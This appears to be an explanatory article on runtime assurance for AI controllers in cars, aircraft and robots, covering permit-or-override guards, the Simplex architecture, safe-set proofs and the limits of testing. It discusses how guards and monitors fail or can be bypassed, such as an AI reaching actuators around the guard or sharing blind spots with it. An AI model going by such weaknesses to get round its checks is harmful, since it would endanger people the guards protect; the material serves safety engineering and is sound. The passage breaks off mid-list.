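# Guards around AI in safety-critical systems: permit-or-override control and its limits

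## What a guard does and why engineers put one around an AI system

A guard is a component that monitors an AI system in control of something dangerous, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm, and can block the AI's commands. In its standard form, the guard either passes the AI's command through unchanged or hands control to a simpler backup that engineers have checked far more thoroughly. This is called permit-or-override control, and it is a form of runtime assurance, the wider practice of keeping a system safe through checks and interventions during operation. A component is assured when there is enough evidence and argument to justify relying on it at the required level of safety. Engineers usually collect that evidence before the system goes into use. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an aviation standard, offers runtime assurance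 as an alternative for functions that are unassured or too complex to assure in advance.

### The control loop

A self-driving car, for example, might be travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead. Its sensors report this state, and the AI controller, the learned component that normally decides what the car does, proposes a command, perhaps to hold this speed and brake later. The guard calculates whether the car could still stop in time after obeying that command. If so, the guard lets it through. If not, the guard discards it, and the car carries out the backup controller's command instead, which here is full braking. The loop then repeats with new sensor readings. Real-time control software commonly runs 10 to 100 such cycles a second, according to *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper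 by Butler and Finelli.

The guard has to act while the car still has room to stop. If a car's brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). If the guard waits until an obstacle is 24 metres away, a collision is already certain, so the switching rule must account for stopping distance.

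*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, describes the guard as a mathematical function that takes the system's state and the main controller's proposed command and returns the command the machine receives. The function has to keep the system within its safety constraints and, as far as those constraints allow, keep the returned command close to the proposed one. It does not depend on how the main controller arrived at its command, so that controller could be a neural network, ordinary software or a person.

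Guards have many names, partly because engineers in many fields have reinvented the idea independently, as Hobbs and colleagues note. A guard may also be called a monitor, guardian, shield, safety cage or safety filter. The AI controller is called the primary, advanced, nominal, complex or unverified controller, and the backup is called the recovery, reversionary or safety controller. A "recovery" controller usually gets the machine out of an emergency and returns control as soon as possible, while a "reversionary" one finishes the job itself, though less well than the AI controller would. The Simplex architecture is the classic permit-or-override design, with an unverified controller, a verified backup and a switch between them.

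"Guardian" is ambiguous because it also names systems that watch a human driver. Toyota Research Institute (2019) contrasted its "Chauffeur", which takes over the driving entirely, with its "Guardian", which runs in parallel with the driver and leaves them in control except when it anticipates or identifies an incident. In an example from MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration*, a driver falls asleep, a dashboard camera detects it and the system brings the car to a safe halt. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system likewise watches a human pilot. These systems use the same loop as a guard around an AI, but their record of catching people's mistakes is only indirect evidence of how well a guard would catch a neural network's mistakes, which may be of a different kind.

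### Why testing the AI is not enough

Testing an AI controller until everyone trusts it without a guard is hard because its failures have to be so rare. The best-known figure comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to makers of large airplanes, classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. This number is not an accident-rate goal, and a calculation that meets it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The guidance also says that no single failure may lead to catastrophe, except in very narrow circumstances.

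The figure follows from the size of a fleet. Regulators want no catastrophic failures in the whole life of an airplane type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each.

Suppose a manufacturer tried to demonstrate such a rate by running the system. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). A system that fails once in 100,000 hours, ten thousand times the target rate, would pass a 10,000-hour test about nine times in ten, even though the test takes more than a year of continuous running. Supporting a claim about a billion hours takes a test of roughly a billion hours, which Bloomfield and Rushby convert to about 115,000 years on one system. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more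 than a century. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that, without other information, n hours without failure justify only even odds of another n.

Butler and Finelli had made this argument three decades earlier, and they also ruled out two ways around it. The first is to test and repair a program repeatedly, then extrapolate from the improvement. They fitted a standard reliability growth model to recorded failures of an experimental program and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the model predicted the required reliability. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The second is to run several separately written programs and let them vote, but their small failure probabilities multiply only if the programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much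 more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is little reason to expect better of neural networks, since some scenes are hard to interpret and may cause them all to fail at once.

Cars are a less extreme case. The United States has a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles driven, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in about 33 million hours. Ten thousand cars driving ten hours a day would cover those hours in under a year, so a large fleet can eventually collect this evidence. However, it does so on public roads after the decision to deploy, and the evidence applies directly only to software that has not changed in the meantime. The public may also want cars to be much safer than this target. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen,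 thought that even a tenth of Germany's roughly 3,200 annual traffic deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. A target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers would be about as demanding as aviation's.

Regulators nevertheless certify airplanes full of software, because testing is only part of the evidence. Engineers also examine the design and construction until they are confident that few or no faults remain, and with this prior confidence the same amount of testing supports a longer prediction of safe operation. In an illustration by Bloomfield and Rushby, 95% confidence that a system is free of faults lets n failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10n more. The first year's small fleet might need only 100,000 safe hours, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and each year's service then supports the prediction for the next.

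This method depends on people who understand why the system works. A neural network has millions or billions of numerical weights set by training, and people have no strong way to show that its good behaviour on the training examples will carry over to similar cases. An AI controller therefore lacks the evidence that would make a feasible amount of testing sufficient. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, stress that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, or that it fails safely in unforeseen conditions. Their proposed remedy includes a runtime layer based on the Simplex pattern.

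### What the guard promises

With a guard in place, engineers have to show that the guard catches the cases where the network brakes incorrectly and that the backup then stops the car, instead of showing that the network brakes correctly in every scene. The guard and the backup can be small and conventional if the safety rule is simple. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check that rule and an ordinary guidance system can enforce it, whatever the AI does. The car is harder because its guard has to locate the obstacle.

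Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, call the promise of a guard "separation", meaning that the safety argument rests on the guard, so developers can retrain, update or replace the AI without repeating it. In practice this helps greatly with learned components, because new versions arrive faster than anyone could recertify the whole control loop. Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying the guard gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and that a guard lets engineers try new control algorithms on real hardware without giving up safety.

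This guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and Wan and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated them precisely before. The simplest is that the AI must be able to reach the machine's controls only through the guard. If an update lets a car's network control the brakes directly, the old safety argument no longer applies to that car.

A rough calculation shows how a guard reduces the reliability required of the AI. The rate of accidents that the AI causes is the rate at which it makes dangerous proposals, multiplied by the chance that the guard and backup fail to stop one. If the AI makes one dangerous proposal in 10,000 hours, and the guard and backup fail on one such proposal in 100,000, the result is one accident in a billion hours. But the chance of failure has to hold for the situations in which the AI goes wrong. If heavy rain blinds both the AI and the guard,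 a figure from dry-weather tests is far too low.

The quality of the AI therefore still matters, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guard is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. A poor AI triggers the guard more often, and a car that makes an emergency stop every few minutes is useless even if it never hits anything. A guard also adds parts that can fail, evidence to produce for certification and openings for an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller could do the job, or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

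### Three things a guard might change

Writers on guards use "intervene" for three different changes, and much of the disagreement about what guards can do comes from mixing them up.

In permit-or-override control, the guard switches control between the AI and a backup. When the guard classifies the AI's command as unsafe, the backup takes over, and the AI has no influence on the car's brakes until the guard switches back. This happens even if the AI's command was nearly right.

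A safety filter, in the narrow sense, changes individual commands. Suppose the AI commands gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, but the car must brake at 4 or more to remain able to stop in time. The filter sends 4 instead. The AI stays in control, and its command on the next cycle may pass unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues point out that abrupt switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant, and that filtering is smoother but generally takes more computation.

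Restricted participation puts a continuing limit on what the AI may do. An AI driving a car with a dirty camera, for example, might have to stay below 30 kilometres an hour and in its lane until someone cleans the lens. The limit can apply even if the AI has not proposed a wrong command, and it covers every later command until it is lifted.

A filter that keeps reducing the speed to 30 km/h can look from the outside exactly like a 30 km/h limit. But the filter repeatedly works out which commands are safe in the current state. The limit reflects a judgement about how far to trust the AI for the time being, and something has to decide when that judgement should change.

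### False alarms and missed detections

A guard can err in two ways, whichever of these changes it makes.

| | Danger is imminent | No danger is imminent |
|---|---|---|
| Guard intervenes | Correct intervention | False alarm |
| Guard does not intervene | Missed detection | Correct permission |

If the guard misses an obstacle, the car hits it. False alarms are also dangerous, because full braking on a clear motorway risks a collision from behind, and people switch off guards that interrupt them for no reason. Which error matters more depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of elevator doors, where failing to detect a person in the doorway is unacceptable, but needless reopening is at worst a nuisance because people can almost always take the stairs.

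For a given set of sensors, designers can mostly reduce missed dangers only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. A guard that brakes whenever the car could not stop with 20 metres to spare will miss fewer real dangers than one that allows 2 metres, but it will also brake for many obstacles that the AI was about to handle. Even rare false alarms add up because the guard checks so often. At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per check would cause an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving, if the errors were independent. These errors are also hard to count in service, because once the guard has braked, nobody can observe whether the AI would have stopped in time.

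## Where the guard sits and what it depends on

A guard is most useful when it works at the moments the AI fails. Whether it can do so depends largely on the system's architecture: where the guard gets its information, which commands it can block and which parts it shares with the AI. Engineers can analyse the architecture before they build the system. They may find that a certain kind of failure would always get past the guard, but they need measurements to know how often that failure occurs.

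### The guard's picture of the world

Bloomfield and Rushby divide an AI controller into two parts, perception and action. Perception turns sensor data into a local model, a description of the machine's immediate surroundings. For a car, the model includes the road layout, signs, other vehicles and pedestrians. The action part chooses commands using this model and general knowledge of how things move.

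Commands are the easier part to check. Conventional software can apply the physics of braking and steering to a proposed command and work out whether the car would hit anything in the local model. But this check is reliable only if the model is accurate. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, and a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead. Perception has missed the pedestrian, and the nearest object in the local model is a lorry 120 metres away. The guard correctly calculates that the car could still stop before the lorry, so it lets the AI hold its speed. It does the same when the pedestrian is 30 metres away and again at 20 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian. A mathematical proof that the guard's calculation is correct would not have prevented the collision, because the error was in the model.

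Much therefore depends on whether the guard can get a reliable local model without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if assured guards that use no machine learning can check and enforce its safety. The aircraft confined to a block of airspace qualifies, as do the many robots that can work inside a similar "virtual cage".

A car among pedestrians is "unassuredly guarded" if its guard needs machine learning to detect them. Researchers can prove that some neural networks give stable outputs when their input changes slightly, but these methods do not yet scale to a self-driving car's object detector, and a stable output can still be wrong. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. For example, running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track instead of a shared road removes the need for sophisticated perception.

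Limits of this kind often cause automated driving to disengage. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of disengagements during test drives. Faults caused 14% of them, while 69% came from a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system worked as designed but the design could not cope with the situation. Functional insufficiencies include both planning and perception errors. A guard that checked only for broken components would have missed the cause of most of these disengagements.

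### Eight arrangements

Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight arrangements built from two kinds of guard. An action guard is conventional software that checks the AI's proposed actions against a local model produced by learned perception. A backup guard uses no machine learning and can override the final command with a simple emergency response such as braking.

| | Arrangement | What the guard sees | What it can override | Is the whole assurable? |
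|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perception and AI actions, no guard | No guard | Nothing | No |
| 2 | AI with a backup guard | A simple picture built without machine learning | The final command | Yes, if the backup covers the hazards |
| 3 | AI with an action guard | The AI's own local model | The AI's actions | No |
| 4 | AI with an action guard and a backup guard | Action guard: the AI's local model. Backup: its own simple picture | Action guard: the AI's actions. Backup: the final command | Yes, through the backup |
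| 5 | AI with an action guard that has separate learned perception | A second local model | The AI's actions | No |
| 6 | AI with an action guard, both using one local model built by diverse perception systems | The combined local model | The AI's actions | Weakly |
| 7 | Arrangement 6 with a backup guard | Action guard: the combined model. Backup: its own simple picture | Action guard: the AI's actions. Backup: the final command | Yes, through the backup |
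| 8 | Arrangement 7 with several backup guards, selected by driving situation | As in 7, with a detector that recognises the situation | As in 7, with the backup suited to the situation | Yes, if the detector is assured too |

Bloomfield and Rushby loosely associate weak assurance with one failure in a thousand, modest assurance with one in a million and strong assurance with one in a billion. Every arrangement that gets a plain "yes" includes a backup guard that works without machine learning.

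The action guard is still useful in arrangements 4 and 7 because it reduces how often the backup has to act. Suppose the AI classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. At close range, the backup would detect an unidentified obstruction and brake hard. An action guard that also treated the object as an obstruction could have changed lanes earlier. Nuclear plants use a similar escalating series of control, limitation and shutdown systems.

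In arrangement 5, a second perception system may well detect a pedestrian that the first one missed, and the car is then probably safer. But nobody can show how often this will happen, so the guard's local model is no better assured than the AI's. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that when the two models differ, one cannot tell from the difference which is wrong, because neither system measures the truth directly. If the guard brakes for a "ghost" object that does not exist, it makes the car less safe.

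Arrangement 6 combines the perception systems' results instead. One design that Hanselaar and colleagues review lets the car plan a path only through space that both systems report as free. This largely prevents ghost objects from triggering the fallback, since the AI already steers around them, but it could tie the two systems' development together. Combining results can also introduce errors. In the 2018 Uber crash, for example, the car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian, which prevented it from predicting her path.

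Arrangement 8 is meant to make the backup less crude by switching between guards to suit the conditions. A guard that combines forward radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic. On a motorway, a guard that looks further ahead, using cameras and conventional image processing, and slows the car down may be better. Each guard has to handle only a narrow set of conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a "micro-ODD", after the operational design domain. The detector that picks the guard becomes critical, since a wrong choice leaves the car with an unsuitable backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task may be simple enough to do without AI.

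For cars, the weak point of all these designs is that the backup covers only some kinds of crash. Automatic emergency braking, the obvious backup, is meant for forward collisions, which make up only some of the 37 categories in a US government study of 5.9 million crashes by human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby report American Automobile Association tests in which current braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against side-on collisions at intersections. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in the fast lane of a motorway.

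A small set of emergency functions might be enough, though, because in the last second before a crash a car can do little except brake or swerve, however the crash began. This shortens the list of responses, but the guard must still detect what is about to hit the car and choose the right response. The AI also has to account for how the backup behaves, and may need to reject a safe and efficient manoeuvre that the backup would wrongly classify as an emergency.

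### What a second channel is worth

Even an unassured guard is valuable if it rarely fails at the same moments as the AI. Suppose the AI and the guard each fail once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system must act correctly to avoid harm. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, demands. Bloomfield and Rushby call this argument simplistic because a hard scene can make both fail at once.

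Even a little shared difficulty can make both channels fail together far more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts. Suppose one demand in 1,000 involves a hard scene, such as low sun on a wet road, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard scenes and never on the others. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 demands overall. If their failures are otherwise independent, both fail on one in 100 hard scenes, or once in 100,000 demands. That is a thousand times as often as the multiplication predicts. Using separate development teams and separate computers would not change this result.

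Testing cannot rule out such a connection at the level needed. To reach the one-in-100-million figure, the guard must fail on no more than one in 10,000 of the occasions when the AI fails. To support that with 95% confidence, testers would have to see the guard catch about 30,000 AI failures in a row. At one AI failure per 10,000 demands, this takes about 300 million demands. Testing the pair directly for joint failures would take roughly as many, so splitting the system into two channels does not reduce the testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby note that hard cases do not "thin out" as people examine more of them, so developers cannot expect to work through them until few remain.

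A more modest claim takes much less testing to support. If the guard catches 29 AI failures in a row, testers can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least nine in ten, provided those failures are typical. Observing that many failures takes about 290,000 demands. The pair would then fail no more than about once in 100,000 demands, a tenfold improvement on the AI alone, and an assured backup would face a tenth as many emergencies. Bloomfield and Rushby give diversity this kind of credit. They accept that engineers can justify modest confidence in independence, and that combinations of perception systems are generally more reliable than the individual systems.

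Designers can make the guard less likely to fail at the same time as the AI by giving it different sensors, different training data or an easier task. For example, the AI may need to know whether an object is a cyclist or a pedestrian to predict its path, while the guard could draw a large safety box around any object. Two identical channels don't help, because they have the same blind spots. Where a guard uses machine learning, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls for checkers that are both diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor.

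### Doer, checker and fallback

In automated driving, permit-or-override control often has three parts. The doer drives, the checker evaluates its commands, and the fallback brings the car to a minimal risk condition if the checker rejects them. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), an industry and academic working group compared architectures for highly automated driving, and the ones it found most suitable shared this pattern. The group also identified sufficient independence between the subsystems as a key challenge.

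*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats the checker as a classifier with two outputs, "allow" and "intervene". In principle, engineers can log every decision and later judge whether it was right. If the checker intervened, they have to simulate what the car would otherwise have done, so their judgment depends on the simulation. The log should also record whether each error was a false alarm or a missed detection, because Salako and Muhammad show that an error count alone can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

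The three parts can fit together in several ways. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compared three versions for a motorway driving system:

- In the channel-wise version, a single checker judges both the doer and the fallback against its own model of the surroundings.
- In the layer-wise version, the doer and the fallback each have their own checker.
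- In AD-EYE, a supervisor with simplified perception sets limits on the doer's operation and hands control to the fallback if the doer breaks them. No component checks the fallback.

In all three, a duplicated selector decides whose commands reach the actuators, the devices that steer and brake the car. The selector is simple enough to verify fully. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) explains that a separate supervisor is needed because the doer may be unable to recognise its own error.

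Drago and colleagues calculated how each version would fare if its complex parts failed at random about once in 100,000 hours and its simple parts once in a million. Over 35,000 hours of operation, the layer-wise version was the least likely to reach an unsafe state. With no time limit, AD-EYE was the most likely to end in a safe stop. The layer-wise car keeps driving after some failures, which leaves time for others to accumulate.

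They also modelled three differently written driving systems that vote on each command. Such systems can disagree even when all are working correctly. At a rate of one such disagreement per 10,000 hours, the voting design was the least safe of all, because each deadlock triggered a pre-planned stop that failed 15% of the time.

These rankings are weak evidence about guards for neural networks. For lack of data, Drago and colleagues gave every complex part the same failure rate, and in their main comparison they assumed that an eighth of those failures were shared. They also assumed that failures occur at random times, whereas perception tends to fail when a scene is hard to interpret. The results are more useful for showing how each design trades continued driving against early stopping.

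A guard can also act earlier, on perception. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), an anomaly monitor looks for objects unlike those in the AI's training data. When it finds one, the car switches to a perception path that uses no AI. Reliable anomaly monitors are hard to build. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observe in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that many such monitors are themselves built with machine learning. Inputs that resemble the training data but still mislead the network are even harder to catch than unfamiliar objects, because nobody knows in advance what they look like.

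### Older patterns from aviation

Aviation engineers had the main parts of this design long before they considered neural networks. Fenn and colleagues start with a single channel, in which one complex function must meet all the safety requirements. An "active-monitor" design adds a monitor that can disconnect the function when its output is wrong, which works if the aircraft can manage without that function. A "backup parallel" design adds a second function that takes over when the main one fails, but the main function has to detect its own failure. A neural network is poorly suited to this because it can produce a wrong answer with no sign of trouble. Combining the monitor and the backup gives a design much like the Simplex architecture.

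The combination is attractive in aviation because it can save a lot of work when the complex function is conventional software. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the most demanding, to level E. In a level A system, the monitor and backup might have to meet level A while the complex function they protect needs only level C. Fenn and colleagues doubt that developers can yet meet even level C for a neural network.

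Some designs look similar but don't reduce the assurance the AI needs. One version of ACAS-Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses neural networks for most situations and a conventional lookup table in regions where the networks are known to perform poorly. Everywhere else the system uses the networks' advice, so the networks need the same assurance as the whole system.

### Three conditions on the structure

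The safety argument for a guard also depends on how the parts connect. The AI must have no path to the actuators that bypasses the guard, including indirect ones. For example, a faulty doer might send a safe trajectory to the checker and a different one to the selector. To catch this, the selector in the channel-wise design that Drago and colleagues describe sends back what it received so that the checker can compare the two.

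A fault in the AI must also not be able to disable the guard. If both run on one computer, a network that takes up all the processing time could stop the guard from acting before its deadline. If both use images cleaned up by the same software, an error in that software would mislead both. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the cleanup software would need the same level of assurance as the guard. Engineers call the separation of critical parts from the rest "partitioning". Bloomfield and Rushby rank the mechanisms that enforce a system's architecture among the hardest engineering problems in computer science, and advise against home-made solutions.

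The guard must also cover every failure that matters. Fenn and colleagues think isolation may be achievable in principle, but they are unsure whether anyone can detect every failure of a neural network under all operating conditions. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) gives the small example of a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the battery may overcharge and overheat. A simple monitor reads the voltage and temperature and can block the estimate to prevent a runaway rise in temperature, the worst outcome.

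Other errors remain, such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value or swings back and forth. Skoglund and colleagues assign the AI component to detect these errors, so it keeps some safety requirements. They tested the network with deliberately disturbed sensor readings to gather evidence that it can meet these requirements.

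## What can be proved about a guard that switches to a backup

If the AI can act only through the guard, engineers can prove that none of its commands will break the safety rule, even if it is badly trained or malicious. However, the proof is about a mathematical model of the machine, so it applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

### From factory upgrades to unverified controllers

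Lui Sha, then at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture so that operators could replace software in a running factory or defence system without risking a breakdown. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a better production process, although a pilot plant had demonstrated it. The last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

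The standard protection against failures was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and his co-authors point out that if engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote any improvement, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings the system down. The Simplex architecture instead allows controllers that behave differently, provided each meets the same safety requirements. An airliner's oxygen masks and its pressurised cabin are redundant in this sense, since either keeps the passengers alive. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while members of the audience inserted bugs of their choice into the control software. Sha and his co-authors report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

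Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Foo's presentation of the article, its central claim is that reliability depends more on having a simple, reliable core for the critical functions than on how diverse the components are.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and a checker then tests in one pass whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

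Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular steering command is correct. The guard therefore checks only whether the backup could still recover after the command. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

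Engineers have since used neural networks in place of the untested upgrade, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) presents two case studies of this.

### States that are safe now and states that stay safe

A machine's state is the list of numbers needed to predict its motion, such as a car's position and speed. The constraint set contains every state that does not break the safety rule at that moment. For a car approaching a wall, this means every state in which the car has not yet hit the wall, including those in which a crash is already certain. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour.

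The safe set contains only states from which the backup can keep the system within the constraint set for all later time. Its key property is forward invariance, which means that once the system is in the set, it stays there as long as the backup is in control. The safe set therefore depends on the backup. A car whose backup brakes gently has a smaller safe set than a car whose backup brakes hard.

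By the main theorem, within the model, no sequence of AI commands can break the safety rule if three conditions hold. The system must start in the safe set, the backup must keep the system in that set from any state inside it, and the guard must always switch to the backup while the system is still inside.

The proof goes from one check to the next. Suppose the system is in the safe set at the current check. The guard passes the AI's command only after calculating that the system will still be in the safe set at the next check. If the guard rejects the command, the backup takes over and keeps the system in the set, because the set is invariant under the backup. In both cases the system is in the safe set at the next check, so the same argument applies to every later check.

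A system could also break the rule between two checks and return to the safe set by the second. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, prove a version of the theorem that rules this out. Their guard passes a command only if the system cannot reach a forbidden state before the next check and the backup can recover from every state the system might be in by then.

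The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will be useful. For a robot among fixed obstacles, the states in which it stands still without touching anything form a valid safe set, but a guard that used this set would never let the robot move. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024), in their review of the field, *The Safety Filter*, recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. A safe set is usually easy to find, and most of the work goes into finding a large one.

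### The stopping calculation

Hobbs and colleagues work through a case in which the largest possible safe set has an exact formula. A vehicle moves along a line towards an obstacle at position 0. Its own position x is negative until it gets there, v is its speed towards the obstacle, and it can brake at a rate of at most 1. It needs a distance of v²/2 to stop and has a distance of −x left, so it can stop in time if −x is at least v²/2. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives the condition h ≥ 0, where

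h = −2x − v².

The value of h is twice the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. For a vehicle 8 units from the obstacle:

| Speed | h | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Stops 3.5 units short |
| 4 | 0 | Stops just as it reaches the obstacle |
| 5 | −9 | Hits the obstacle at speed 3 |

All three states are in the constraint set, but only the first two are in the safe set.

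To see that the set is invariant, let u be the vehicle's acceleration, with u = −1 for full braking. Then h changes at a rate of −2v(1 + u). Under full braking this rate is zero, so a vehicle that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0 until it stops. With any weaker braking, h falls. Once the vehicle is at rest or moving away, it is enough that x has not passed 0.

This gives the switching rule. The guard predicts the state that the AI's command would produce by the next check, passes the command if h would still be at least zero, and otherwise brakes. A simpler rule looks only at the current state and switches to the backup once h has fallen to a small positive buffer. (The formula that Hobbs and colleagues print for this rule has the inequality reversed, but their explanation requires this direction.)

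A real car needs more room because its brakes do not act at once. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres, to stop. But suppose the guard lets the AI continue at one check and intervenes at the next, and the brakes act up to 0.3 seconds after the first check. If the AI accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for the full 0.3 seconds, the car covers 6.1 metres and reaches 20.9 metres per second, from which it needs another 36.4 metres to stop. The guard therefore has to take over when the obstacle is about 42.5 metres away.

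The guard needs the extra 9.2 metres because it does not trust the AI. Six of them would be necessary even if the AI only held its speed, and the other 3.2 allow for the possibility that it accelerates. A guard that reads the AI's command before it takes effect sometimes needs less distance. If the command is to hold speed, 39.3 metres are enough.

In general, for speed v, braking rate b, greatest acceleration a and delay T, the extra distance is (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2). Cutting the delay from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds reduces this distance from 9.2 to 3.0 metres. Faster checks and brakes therefore give the AI more freedom without weakening the proof.

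### Checks computed in advance and checks made during operation

Few machines have a safe set with such a short formula. For the others, one option is to compute the set on a large computer before the machine goes into service. Hsu and colleagues describe an exact method that treats the problem as a game between the controller and a disturbance, such as wind, that is always as harmful as possible. The computer divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the failures to find every state from which the controller can still avoid them.

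The computation this method requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables.

For larger systems, engineers usually settle for a smaller set that is easier to find. They might look for an energy-like function that always falls while the backup is in control, so that a system starting below a certain level stays below it. Yang and colleagues use a related function called a barrier certificate. It is positive in every forbidden state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases under the backup, so the system cannot get from a starting state to a forbidden one. For some systems, an optimisation program can find such a function. Numerical errors occasionally make the program's answer wrong,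 so Yang and colleagues check each certificate with a separate logic solver.

The other option is to simulate the backup during operation. At each check, the guard simulates the AI's proposed command followed by the backup's manoeuvre. It passes the command if the simulated path never breaks the rule and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling in clear air. This takes one simulation per check instead of a calculation over a trillion grid points. It also adapts more easily to change. If a truck takes on a heavy load, the guard can update the mass in its simulation, whereas a safe set computed in advance might no longer be valid.

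Prediction errors grow with the length of the simulated path. A simulation also calculates the state only at certain moments, so the system could break the rule unnoticed between them. Hobbs and colleagues consider this acceptable for most practical purposes and note that finer time steps or a tighter constraint can deal with it. If the wind or the road surface is uncertain, the guard has to compute the whole range of paths the machine might take. Fast methods overestimate this range, and the overestimate accumulates, so the guard intervenes earlier than it needs to.

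A guard can combine the two options. The larger the set computed in advance, the shorter the simulation needed to reach it. Hobbs and colleagues found that the two kinds of guard behaved almost identically on the stopping problem.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe a guard for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. In advance, they divided the possible curves in the path into narrow ranges and computed, for each range, the states from which the backup can steer the robot back. During operation, the guard checks the curves ahead and accepts only states that are safe for all of them. A single set of states safe for every possible curve would be smaller and restrict the AI more. The guard's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds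 at worst, which is less than a tenth of the control period.

The robot experiments also showed that how far ahead the guard must look depends on the model. When Jäger and colleagues simulated the robot with the equations from their proof, predicting one step ahead was enough to keep it safe. They needed a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the guard must look when the robot does not follow those equations exactly, and they checked the answer on the physical robot.

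### Storing a safe path instead of verifying the backup

So far the backup has been a controller that engineers verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, do without this by having the guard keep a complete escape plan in memory. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. A backup planner, which can itself be a neural network, proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the AI's command and is meant to end safely.
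3. The guard simulates the sequence. If it never breaks the safety rule, even when its last command repeats forever, the guard stores it in place of the old plan.
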